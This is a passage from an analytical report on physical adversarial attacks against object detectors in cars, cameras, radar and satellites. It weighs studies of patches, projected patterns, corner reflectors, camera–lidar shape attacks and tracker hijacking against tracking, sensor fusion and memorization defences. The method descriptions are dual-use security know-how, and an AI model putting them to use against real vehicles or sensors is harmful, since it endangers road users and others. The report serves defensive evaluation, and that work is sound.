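One figure of 42 is a fall in average precision and the other is the share of signs missed, so they match only by coincidence. Random ovals hid half as many signs as the computed ones, so computing the arrangement added only about 21 percentage points. The detector still found most of the signs, though often late. The film also worked fairly well against another detector, perhaps because large, blurry shapes can't depend on the fine quirks of a single network. In digital tests, it lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision for stop signs from 94% to 55%.

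The main obstacle is access to the lens. Zolfi and colleagues assume that the attacker can touch it, for instance somewhere in the supply chain, but anyone who can do that can also cover it with something simpler. They put plain coloured films, which require no computation, on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. With a red film, the car missed a stop sign, and with a cyan one, it displayed a red traffic light as green. In the webcam test, though, plain films also hid most other objects, which a driver would probably notice. A film computed to hide only the target objects is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who needs the camera to appear to work normally.

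### A pattern tuned on the live target

A projector lets the attacker change an object's appearance without touching the object or the camera. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used one to avoid the loss of effectiveness when a patch is printed. They first measured this loss on five objects. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch from a $35,000 printer. They attribute the loss partly to the printer's colours, because 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. This is weak evidence, since 78% of pixels also differed between successive pictures of an unchanged scene.

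Another method computes the pattern using the real object. A projector casts a pattern onto the object, a camera films the result, and a program runs the detector on the image, adjusts the pattern and repeats the process. The images show how the projector, the surface and the camera change the colours, so the program can correct for those changes.

The journal version of December 2025 reports ten runs per object. Projected patterns reduced YOLOv3's average confidence to 0 for a stop sign, a potted plant and a cup, and to 0.04 for a toy car. With printed patches, average confidence stayed at 0.96 or higher for all four. But the patches were weak even before they were printed. In the first experiment, the digital versions lowered YOLOv3's average only from 0.96 to 0.55.

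Tuning the pattern on the object removes the digital-to-physical gap, but the pattern still has to transfer between detectors. The stop-sign pattern that defeated YOLOv3 had no effect on Faster R-CNN, SSD or RetinaNet, and it lowered YOLOv11's confidence by only 31%. The program also needs the detector's response to each new picture. An attacker would normally get this by running a copy of the detector on pictures from their own camera, but a passing car has a different camera in a different place. Even the small difference in viewpoint between the two lenses of a stereo camera mattered. When the team filmed the toy car through both and kept the higher score, the average score rose from 0.04 to 0.29.

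The team also tested 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle on the toy car. Distance made the largest difference. The detector's confidence fell by a median of under 1% at half a metre, 16% at one metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector couldn't find the car even without a pattern, so the attack worked best where detection was already close to failing. The effect also depended on surface colour, as projected patterns completely hid white, light grey and yellow cups but lowered confidence by only about 45% on orange and blue ones.

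Room light had no statistically significant effect, but the team tested only 100 to 400 lux, which are ordinary indoor levels. A projector can add light but can't remove any. If the surroundings provide $E_a$ lux and the projector adds up to $E_p$, the brightest parts of the pattern exceed the darkest by a factor of at most

$$\frac{E_a+E_p}{E_a}$$

The strongest projector in the study produced 6,000 lumens, which is 6,000 lux when spread over one square metre. In a room lit at 400 lux, the projected area receives 16 times as much light as the surface around it. In direct sunlight, at roughly 100,000 lux, it receives only 1.06 times as much, and the pattern almost disappears. The January 2025 preprint by Biton and colleagues lists lighting among the method's limits. That limit fits this calculation better than the indoor result does.

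In an outdoor test against YOLOv4, the projector lowered a parked car's detection score from 0.95 to 0 and a stop sign's from 0.95 to 0.39. A detector with a threshold of 0.25 would still report the stop sign. The projector can't follow a moving object, and a bicycle has too little surface to project onto. The attacker also has to leave a lit projector within sight of the target, although switching it off removes the evidence.

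### Changing the data instead of the scene

An attacker who alters the images between the camera and the model avoids the problems of printing, light and viewing angle. If they know the model, they can realistically expect the near-perfect success rates seen in digital tests. Zhang and colleagues left out this route because it requires a cyberattack, and an intruder in the network has more destructive options.

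The intruder could, for example, replay yesterday's footage, delete the detector's output or shut the system down. None of this requires knowledge of the model, and replayed footage also fools a guard watching the screen. An adversarial pattern is a poor choice for such an intruder by the test Gilmer and colleagues proposed.

This argument assumes that someone who can change the pictures can also reach the rest of the system, which isn't true when pictures pass between separate services. Suppose a mining company must send aerial photographs of its site to a regulator, whose software counts the excavators. The company controls the photographs but can't change the regulator's detector or report, so it can affect the count only by altering the photographs.

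Even then, the company could paint the excavators out, which would also fool a person looking at the photograph. A computed pattern is better than retouching only if the photograph must still look right to someone who knows what is there, such as an inspector who has visited the site. In the Chinese tax fraud that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed, the criminals similarly controlled the pictures that a face-recognition app received but not the software that checked them.

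### Why print does nothing to radar

Attacks that use ink or visible light work only on cameras. The strength of a radar echo depends on an object's shape and material, and ordinary ink changes neither. RAND simulated a radar band with a wavelength of about two centimetres, roughly 200 times the thickness of a sheet of paper, so a printed sheet hardly affects the pulses.

To change a radar picture, Zhang and colleagues explain, the attacker has to add energy to what the receiver collects, either by transmitting or by reflecting the radar's own pulses. They studied the *corner reflector*, a set of three metal plates at right angles that sends a pulse back the way it came. Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross-section. For square plates with sides of length $a$ and a wavelength $\lambda$, its highest value is

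$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

A reflector one foot (30.5 centimetres) wide has a radar cross-section of about 520 square metres at a wavelength of 2.5 centimetres, close to RAND's figure of 500. The cross-section grows with the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the echo 16 times as strong. A cheap object that one person can carry therefore shows up clearly in a radar picture, and the attacker avoids the size problem that makes printed patches impractical at long range.

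RAND's test was a simulation. The team trained a RetinaNet detector on MSTAR in Context, an existing data set that places radar images of ten types of military vehicle in larger radar scenes, so that it could find and identify the vehicles. They then added the computed echo of a one-foot reflector.

| Reflectors | Detector | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 57 |
| At the centre of each vehicle | original | 32 |
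| At random places in the scene | original | 57 |
| At the centre of each vehicle | retrained on such pictures | 56 |

The reflectors worked only when they were on the vehicles, and retraining removed almost all of the effect. Zhang and colleagues tried every possible position for three reflectors in a few pictures and found that they were most effective when clustered around a single vehicle. They consider the tactic poor even without retraining, because a bright spot suggests something man-made, simple software can find it without AI, and it may prompt the defender to send a camera.

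A correct box with the wrong type of vehicle also lowers mAP, so the fall from 57 to 32 doesn't show how many vehicles disappeared. The recovery to 56 depends on the defender already knowing the tactic and being able to produce examples of it. The team didn't test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle's echo completely. They expect these would work but would be hard to move. The reflectors also didn't form a computed pattern like those in camera attacks. The computed patches in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* hid many objects, so RAND's result doesn't show that radar detectors are safe from better-designed attacks.

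### What a second sensor adds

If a patch hides an object from the camera but not the radar, the outcome depends on how the system combines their data. Suppose an attacked camera misses an object 90% of the time, while lidar and radar each miss it 5% of the time, independently.

| Rule for reporting an object | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|
| The camera detects it | 90% |
| The camera or the lidar detects it | 4.5% |
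| The camera and the lidar both detect it | 90.5% |
| At least two of camera, lidar and radar detect it | 8.8% |

The second rule is the safest against hiding attacks, but it accepts every sensor's false alarms, and a car that brakes for objects that aren't there is also dangerous. Some attackers try to cause these false alarms. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack on camera and lidar that makes a car detect an object that doesn't exist. A designer who responds by requiring the sensors to agree makes hiding attacks easier.

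The 2018 Uber crash shows how a car can waste good sensor data by combining it badly. Zhang and colleagues took the official investigation report to suggest that the car acted on each sensor's detections as they came in, instead of fusing them. The camera detected the pedestrian only two seconds before the impact. The software had been tracking something for longer, but whenever it labelled her "other", it assumed she was standing still. Uber later changed the software so that relabelling an object no longer erases its past positions, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

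This case is the basis for RAND's advice to keep a continuous record of each object. Without one, a patch could do harm by making an object's label flicker, even if it never hid the object.

### Attacks on camera and lidar together

A second sensor helps most when the two fail independently, and an attacker can try to make them fail together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) described an attack on both kinds of sensor. It was published about two months before RAND finished its research, though Zhang and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks were limited to one kind of sensor.

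One attack targeted cameras and lidar together by changing an object's shape instead of its colours. Stickers barely affect lidar, which measures distances, but a dented surface changes both the lidar's measurements and the shading in the camera's picture. Starting from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, a program moved points on its surface until neither sensor's model detected it. In digital tests on real driving scenes, the attack hid objects from both sensors more than 90% of the time in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems.

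The physical tests were smaller. The team 3D-printed a 75-centimetre cube and drove a car with a lidar around it. The lidar model detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in one of 108. The team then lost access to the car, so they tested both sensors on a miniature road with a cone at about one-seventh scale. Both sensors missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions and the ordinary cone at one. All the positions corresponded to a cone about three metres in front of a real car. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the ordinary one in none.

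This is strong evidence that two sensors can miss the same object, but the attack relies on demanding assumptions. The attacker had full knowledge of both models, although objects made for one combination of models also went undetected by other combinations about 75% of the time. The attacker also made the object from scratch, which works for someone who wants a car to hit an obstacle but not for someone hiding a truck or a person, whose shape is already fixed. Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding radar to the sensor fusion, but warn that changing an object's shape may affect radar too.

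Their targets used *late fusion*, which runs a separate model for each sensor and then merges the results. Many newer models use *early fusion*, which combines data or intermediate features from both sensors before making a single decision. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fusion is Not Enough* that a patch seen only by the camera can spoil the combined result in these models. The damaged image features mix with the lidar's good ones, and there is no separate lidar detection to check the result against.

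Cheng and colleagues attacked six fusion models and one camera-only model, using stored recordings from real cars. Patches attached to a target object lowered its average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16. A patch on the road also made two of the fusion models miss nearby objects, cutting mean average precision (mAP) from 0.82 to 0.35. The other models resisted patches on the background. To learn which kind of model they were attacking, the researchers computed which parts of the image most affected its scores, which required access to the model. They also tested the attack in simulation and with physical patches, but the figures above come from digital tests, so they don't include the losses from printing and filming.

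An attacker can also use a different tool for each sensor. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes devices that record a lidar's laser pulses and fire delayed copies back, which creates false points without touching the sensor. Better hardware has improved their ability to hide real objects. But *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) notes that altering lidar data usually takes laser equipment or an industrial 3D printer, so it costs more than a camera patch and is harder to do in changing traffic. Combining a laser with a sticker also requires precise timing, which is one reason Cao, Wang and colleagues looked for a single object that affects both sensors.

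Objects that fool one lidar detector don't easily fool others. *OBJVanish* (2025) found in simulated tests that changing the features of a single object didn't produce an attack that worked across detectors. Combinations of several objects did better, so the method hides a person by placing suitable objects around them. To stay hidden while walking, the person would have to carry those objects along.

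Researchers seem to have done little testing of attacks on sensor fusion. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars and found that only six interfere with the fusion step. Most of the 48 rely on stored data or simulation. One study used physical objects that disturbed camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Sixteen proposed fusion as a defence but, according to the review, gave no evidence that it would stop the attacks in question. Most attacks on lidar and radar assume full knowledge of the model, and black-box attacks, which don't, are largely confined to cameras.

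A second sensor usually makes an object harder to hide, but how much harder depends on how the system combines the sensors' data, and few studies have measured the difference. The review covers only road vehicles, and many shop and street cameras have no second sensor.

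## Whether missed frames make the whole system fail

A pattern can reach the camera and fool the detector most of the time without the system losing the object, because video gives the detector many chances to find it. That is the reasoning behind the estimate by Zhang and colleagues that a detector would still find a vehicle hidden in 99% of frames every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The estimate treats frames as independent, but detections probably come in runs. If an average run lasts $L$ frames, then at 30 frames a second a new run starts on average every

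$$\frac{L}{30\times 0.01}\approx 3.3L\ \text{seconds}$$

With runs of 30 frames, the detector would find the vehicle for one second in every hundred, and the vehicle would have about a 90% chance of going unseen for ten seconds, compared with 5% if frames were independent. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long the runs are.

Detections in many consecutive frames can help the defender more than the same number of scattered detections, because many systems don't act on a single frame.

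### How a tracker picks up and drops an object

A self-driving car usually has a tracker between its detector and its brakes. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the most common design. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. When a new frame arrives, it predicts where each object's bounding box should now be, matches the detector's boxes to these predictions by overlap, and corrects each prediction using the matching box.

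The usual tool for this is a *Kalman filter*, which Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, found in both Apollo and Autoware, the open-source driving systems. It takes a weighted average of the predicted position $x_{\text{pred}}$ and the detected position $z$:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z-x_{\text{pred}})$$

The weight $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the filter rates the detector as more reliable. If the filter predicts a car 20 metres ahead, the detector puts it at 21 metres and $K$ is 0.3, the new estimate is 20.3 metres. If the detector finds nothing, the tracker relies on its prediction and moves the box at the last known velocity, so a short gap in detections doesn't erase the object.

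The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in $H$ frames in a row, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes a track after $R$ frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation that $H$ cover 0.2 seconds and $R$ cover 2 seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

They concluded from this that a hiding attack needs a success rate above 98% (59 frames out of 60), which no published attack had reached. That figure is only a rough guide. If frames were independent, a patch with a 98.3% success rate would hide an object in all of a given 60 frames only 36% of the time. If misses cluster, a much lower average success rate can be enough, as long as the cluster comes at the right moment. Jia and colleagues also note that real systems tend to use smaller settings. Apollo's are 4 and 6 frames, and a patch that works 90% of the time would produce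 six misses in a row 53% of the time.

The two settings also protect against different things. This table uses 6 and 60 frames and assumes independent frames:

| Share of frames in which the object is hidden | Average time before a new object gets a track | Chance that an existing track ends within the next 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 seconds | practically none |
| 50% | 4 seconds | practically none |
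| 90% | 10 hours | 0.2% |
| 99% | over 1,000 years | 55% |

A tracker makes it hard to lose an object it is already following, but it also makes it harder to detect a new one, so it isn't always an extra obstacle for the attacker. If someone walks into a camera's view already wearing a pattern, the system has no existing track of them. The long times in the table would be much shorter in practice, because detections come in runs, and an operator can lower $H$, though this causes more false alarms.

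The last row also creates a problem for the 3.3-second argument, because isolated detections would never start a track under these settings. The software would have to store single detections and link them across gaps in which a truck at 50 km/h travels 46 metres. That seems feasible on an empty desert road but much harder in traffic.

An attacker can also target the tracker. Jia and colleagues made the detector report a box slightly to one side of the real vehicle, which gave the track a false velocity. Once the track had drifted away, the real vehicle no longer matched it and went untracked until the tracker started a new track. In 20 clips of street video, the attack succeeded nearly every time when it controlled three consecutive frames, while erasing the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

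With the recommended settings, this attack would hide an object only briefly. It counted as successful once the vehicle lost its old track of the object, but the vehicle would start a new one after 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels less than three metres. The false track can last two seconds and could cause needless braking. All the tests altered stored video, with a separate pattern for each frame, so they don't show that one printed patch could do the same.

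### Stop signs in a driving simulator

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* gives the clearest evidence that a detector can fail often without affecting the car. In it, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, and Drexel University printed full-size stop signs carrying published attacks, placed them beside a road and filmed them as they would appear from an approaching car, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then ran a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections at those rates.

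The most successful attack had a component-level success rate of 71%. Yet none of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car overrun the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each combination and speed. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car had to brake.

That point follows from the car's speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. The stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

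| Speed | Hard braking (6 m/s²) | Gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

A car travelling at 30 mph must detect the sign from at least 15 metres away to stop in time, even if it brakes hard. Under one of the attacks, from 2019, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At that rate, a tracker would start following the sign almost at once.

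The 71% figure, for the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues on YOLOv2, was also inflated. It is a plain average over all nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 metres, YOLOv2 didn't detect even an ordinary sign, but each band counted as a success rate of about 100%. In the four bands where YOLOv2 could detect an ordinary sign, the attack's average success rate was 35%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. So part of the gap between the component and system results came from crediting the attack for signs the detector would have missed anyway.

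The researchers then asked whether the attacks had failed because cars are hard to fool or because the attackers had ignored how cars drive. Earlier attackers had trained their patterns evenly over a wide range of apparent sizes. Many of those sizes don't matter, because a car that first recognises a sign inside its stopping distance can't stop in time. The researchers kept the underlying attack methods but focused the training on the stretch of road where detecting the sign could still change the outcome, and accounted for how often the camera captures the sign at each size.

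The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The effect of the change is easiest to follow for YOLOv5, the target of the original 2022 attack. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv5 found the sign.

| Distance | Ordinary sign | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 53% |
| 20–25 m | 99% | 88% | 7% |
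| 25–30 m | 89% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 30–35 m | 52% | 4% | 0% |

At 35 mph, a car that brakes hard must be tracking the object by the time it is 20 metres away. Just before that point, the detector found the original pattern in 88% of frames and the redesigned one in 7%. The original pattern caused no violations, while the redesigned one caused a violation in all ten runs. At 30 mph, the redesigned pattern caused a violation in eight of ten runs. At 25 mph, the car can start tracking as late as 10 metres away, and by then the detector finds even the redesigned pattern in 96% of frames. The car always stopped at this speed until the researchers changed the pattern again, and then it overran the line in only one of ten runs.

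The original attacks therefore failed partly because of their design, so a low system-level success rate for an old pattern is weak evidence about what a better-informed attacker could do. Much the same happened with the 2017 stop signs. However, this attacker knew the detector's parameters and had a good idea of how fast the car would be going.

The original attacks' violation rate of zero also depends on the settings. When the researchers varied the tracker and the braking, the car committed violations in 18% of runs at 35 mph with the original YOLOv5 pattern. With gentle braking, the rate was 20% with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it was zero for both. Some of these violations may have had nothing to do with the pattern. Under gentle braking, the car would have to react at 36 metres, where YOLOv5 detected the ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames,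 and the researchers give no violation rate for ordinary signs under those conditions.

The original attacks worked better on pedestrians than on stop signs. The 2019 adversarial T-shirt design led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version did so in 82%. The patterns were added digitally, so printing and creases didn't weaken them, and again there is no figure for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. But the claim that detector attacks have no effect on driving clearly doesn't extend from stop signs to pedestrians.

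The simulation also relies on the assumption behind the 3.3-second estimate, because it deleted detections within each band independently from frame to frame. This makes long gaps less likely. Real misses probably cluster, so the original attacks might have caused some violations on a real road. Ten runs without a violation are also compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

### Four cars on a car-park roof

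Much of the same team later tested real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They used four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. Two could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs, with one recognising both. The team reproduced three published hiding attacks, computed each separately on two public detectors, and stuck the printed patterns to real signs on the roof of a parking structure. They tested 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, running each three times.

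In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign in every run. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The other four attacks on that car's stop-sign function failed, as did all six on its speed-limit function. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. The published rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 90%, failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a published rate of 19%.

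Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any single combination. The cars also drove at 5 mph for safety, which made the test harder for the attacker. From 50 metres away, a car at that speed has 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so an attack that failed in the test might have worked at normal speed. Many of the failures could also have happened because the attacks didn't transfer to the cars' detectors, since nobody outside the manufacturers knows which detectors the cars use.

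Wang and colleagues think another cause was that some cars keep responding to a sign after it is gone, which outsiders hadn't known. The researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited for up to a minute. When they then drove past the empty spot, three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the place where the sign had stood, and the stop sign stayed on the display until that point.

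Cars with *spatial memorization* remember a sign they have detected until they pass it, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary tracker forgets an object within about three seconds. A hiding attack on these cars therefore fails if they detect the sign even once during the approach.

The argument that memorization stopped the attacks is based on the arithmetic, because the results from the four cars don't show it by themselves. The one car that didn't memorize signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that two attacks defeated did memorize them. Still, four cars are too few to refute the explanation.

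### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Suppose a car has 30 separate chances to memorize a sign as it approaches, and a pattern hides the sign at each of them with probability 0.9. The sign stays hidden only if the pattern works every time:

$$0.9^{30}\approx 4\%$$

With a probability of 0.99 at each moment, the result is 74%. A fake sign has the opposite requirement, because the car needs to detect it only once. Even if the fake works at a given moment with a probability of just 0.1, the chance that the car memorizes it is

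$$1-(1-0.1)^{30}\approx 96\%$$

Wang and colleagues turned this into a measure that anyone can calculate from ordinary detector tests. Let $d$ be the distance at which the detector normally first finds the sign, $v$ the speed of the car and $t$ the shortest time it needs to memorize a sign. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ chances. If the tester divides it into $n$ equal bands and the attack's success rate in band $i$ is $f_i$, each band holds $d/(nvt)$ of those chances, and the success rates for a hidden and a fake sign are

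$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Multiplying the results for each distance band, instead of averaging them, prevents good results at one distance from making up for bad results at another. It also removes the flaw in the 71% figure, because a band where the detector never sees the sign contributes a factor of one and so doesn't change the product.

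The team printed the three attacks again, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres, and calculated both scores:

| Hiding attack | Known detector, average per frame | Known detector, SysHA | Six other detectors, average per frame | Six other detectors, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
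| The 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The three attacks' average success rate on unfamiliar detectors fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, but success rose for fake signs. Zhao and colleagues' fake-sign attack had done worse than their hiding attack when scored frame by frame. By the new measure, it succeeded 87.6% of the time on the known detector and 64.2% on the others.

Two of the hiding attacks scored better on detectors they weren't made for than on the one they were. This is probably due to averaging over six models, because one or two models that are easy to fool can raise the average even if scores on the rest are near zero.

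The revised rates also depend heavily on $t$, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The shortest display the team tried was one second, which was enough for all three cars. For example, a pattern might hide a sign 90% of the time at every distance up to 30 metres from a car doing 25 mph. The sign would then stay hidden on 75% of approaches if memorizing takes a full second, but on fewer than 1% if it takes a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of times and over three speeds. Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at one moment doesn't make success at the next more likely, which again probably understates what a consistent pattern can do. The ranking of hidden and fake signs is much more reliable than the exact percentages, because for equal success rates SysAA can never be lower than SysHA.

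A later road test fits that ranking. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes fake signs that two commercial cars displayed as real in 97% of passes. The testers moved each car away after every run to clear its memory.

A car that memorizes a stop sign won't necessarily stop for it, and may memorize it too late to stop. Wang and colleagues' metric, SysHA, counts an attack as a failure if the car displays the stop sign at any time before passing it. That includes cases where the car first recognises the sign from five metres away, too close to stop at 25 mph. For a self-driving car, SysHA may therefore be too strict on the attacker. If the display is only meant to remind a human driver, SysHA may be too lenient, because the driver may have seen the sign anyway.

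Qi Alfred Chen of UC Irvine co-wrote the papers on the tracker, the simulation and the car tests, so their findings aren't fully independent.

### When other software overrules the model

Maps, satellite positioning and simple control rules can also stop a model's error from affecting how the car drives. Wong, Li and colleagues tested this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), using CARLA, a free driving simulator with a public competition for driving programs. They chose three entries that use only cameras to see the road and placed adversarial patches in the simulated town. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning the program's reaction changed where the car went and what its camera recorded next.

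Patches designed to make the car stop worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it off course failed on TCP and NEAT, the two programs for which the paper reports results. These patches made the models plan a turn in the wrong direction, but the steering commands hardly changed. Both programs compare the model's plan with the next point on their GPS route and ignore the plan if it points too far away from that point. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the attack succeeded. In NEAT it still failed, probably because of the controller that turns planned routes into steering. Wong and colleagues calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

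The attacker in these tests knew the model's parameters, and the researchers switched off the simulator's lighting on the patch because daylight bleached its colours. None of the attacks hid an object, but the difference between stopping and steering suggests when a hiding attack would matter. The programs could use GPS to check where the road went, but they relied on the camera alone to detect whether the way was clear. Similarly, a car can use a map to locate a permanent stop sign that its camera has missed, but not a pedestrian. Few cars seem to use maps even for signs. Of the 13 brands with sign recognition that Wang and colleagues looked up, 12 mention only the camera on their websites and in their manuals.

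Some newer driving software uses a single network to turn camera images directly into a planned path, so an attacker has no separate detector or tracker to get past. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports attacks on such planners, tested on recorded drives. One fixed patch led to collisions in 13.6% of cases, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could alter every pixel of every frame. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a closed-loop attack on a physical test vehicle that was supposed to drive straight. Patterns on a phone screen steered it left by an average of 20.5 degrees and then right by 13.1 degrees, so the effect lasted long enough to control the vehicle and not just disturb it.

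In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) ran closed-loop tests on two small robot cars. They cited the stop-sign simulations as a main reason for testing whole vehicles. For most of their attacks, they assume the attacker has already broken into the car's software. The exception uses a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track.

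All three projects concern where a vehicle goes, not what it fails to see. Recent work on object detection still often tests only the detector. Zhu and colleagues placed their patches on trucks in CARLA, but only ran the detector on sample images taken from several viewpoints. Yuan and Zhang point out that the main physical test collections are fixed pictures, so testers can't send a camera along a different path past the same patch.

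### Where a single picture decides

A system that takes only one picture has no tracker and no later frames in which to detect an object it missed. A patch that works in 90% of frames hides an object from a single photograph 90% of the time. Over ten seconds of video, if frames were independent, it would have almost no chance of working in every frame. Zhang and colleagues wrote that there is no practical difference between video and still images, because software splits video into frames before analysing it, but this is true only of the detector, not of the whole system.

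One missed frame can be enough to make a satellite system fail, because a satellite may photograph a place once and not return for hours or days. An attacker therefore needs only one success per pass. A patch that works 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of hiding an object through 30 daily passes if each pass is independent. The passes may instead tend to succeed or fail together, because a parked vehicle carries the same patch every day, although the weather and camera angle change. Satellites also record the least detail of any of these cameras, so a patch that fits on a car roof is only a few pixels wide in their pictures.

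A roadside or entrance camera that takes one close picture of each passing vehicle suits an attacker better. It captures the pattern in detail, and a single miss may leave no record that the vehicle was there. The camera's owner can remove much of that advantage by taking several pictures from different distances, so that the pattern has to work at all of them.

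## Whether an attacker would choose this method and how fast defenders adapt

A computed pattern has the best chance of working against a camera that takes one close picture, but a driver who wants to avoid that camera could also take another road. Gilmer and colleagues' test is whether the attacker has an easier option of this kind. That depends on what each option takes to carry out, whether it also fools people, and how long a pattern keeps working after the defender starts to respond.

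### Simpler ways to hide

The costs below are rough, because they vary with the size of the object and how long it has to stay hidden.

| Method | Cost | Does it also fool people? | Knowledge of the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | very low | hides what the object is, but not that something is there | none | the object usually has to stay parked |
| Camouflage net | low | often, from a distance | none | takes time to put up and take down |
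| Smoke | low | yes, but it shows that someone is hiding something | none | lasts only minutes |
| Decoy | from very low to the price of a missile | if it is good enough | none | draws attention away but leaves the real object in view |
| Covering or removing a sign | almost nothing | yes | none | passers-by may report it |
| Ordinary paint in an unusual design | low | no | little or none | makes the object conspicuous |
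| Computed pattern | printing, plus the work of computing and testing | no | the model or a good surrogate | may fail when filmed |

How much it matters that a computed pattern doesn't fool people depends on how many of the pictures people look at. Suppose a pattern fools the detector with probability $a$, people look at a share $h$ of the pictures and always recognise the object, and a net fools both people and software with probability $b$. The pattern is the better choice if

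$$a(1-h)>b$$

With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.5$, the pattern beats the net only if people look at less than 17% of the pictures. They look at far fewer than that in RAND's imagined conflict, so a pattern that worked reliably could compete with a net there. It couldn't compete at a guarded checkpoint, where people look at nearly every picture ($h$ is close to 1).

Simple methods can also be impractical, so a fair comparison has to judge them as strictly as the computed ones. Zhang and colleagues considered and rejected three other ways to hide an object from radar: putting it behind a hill, putting it near power lines, and coating it with radar-absorbing paint. The attacker doesn't control the radar's viewing direction, power lines help only where they already exist, and the paint is very expensive.

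Crude methods may also be easier to detect. In RAND's speech experiments, a standard statistical analysis clearly separated the crudely altered recordings from ordinary ones, so a defender could flag them. The adversarial recordings were much harder to distinguish from ordinary ones. Printed adversarial patterns are mostly not so well hidden, because they tend to be brighter and stranger than their surroundings.

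A computed pattern makes most sense for someone who has to be in plain view of people who won't care how the person is dressed. A shopper can't walk around under a camouflage net, and a mask would alarm the staff, but a loud shirt is legal and most people would ignore it.

### Tyres, stripes and decoys in war

Armies have recently used several kinds of visual deception that could affect automated systems. The purpose is often a guess by outsiders.

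| Case | What is confirmed | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on the wings of Russian aircraft, 2023 | pictures show the tyres | that they were meant to confuse image recognition |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | pictures show at least two designs | that the stripes target AI, and whether they work |
| American decoys over Iran, 2026 | wreckage of the decoys | how well they worked |

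The tyres baffled observers when the pictures appeared. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought them up in a discussion the following year. Her interest shows that American officials took seriously the idea that the tyres could confuse image recognition, but it doesn't establish what the Russian crews intended. If that was their aim, they chose a method that costs almost nothing and needs no computation.

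The trucks are better documented. Pictures of them appeared in June 2026, while Ukrainian drones were attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Mail.ru's *«Зебра» и листья на грузовиках ослепляют украинские дроны*, which summarises an article in the American publication The War Zone, describes one design with straight stripes and another resembling swirling leaves. The paint covers nearly every outer surface, including the wheels. According to The War Zone, it disrupts weapons that compare live images with stored ones.

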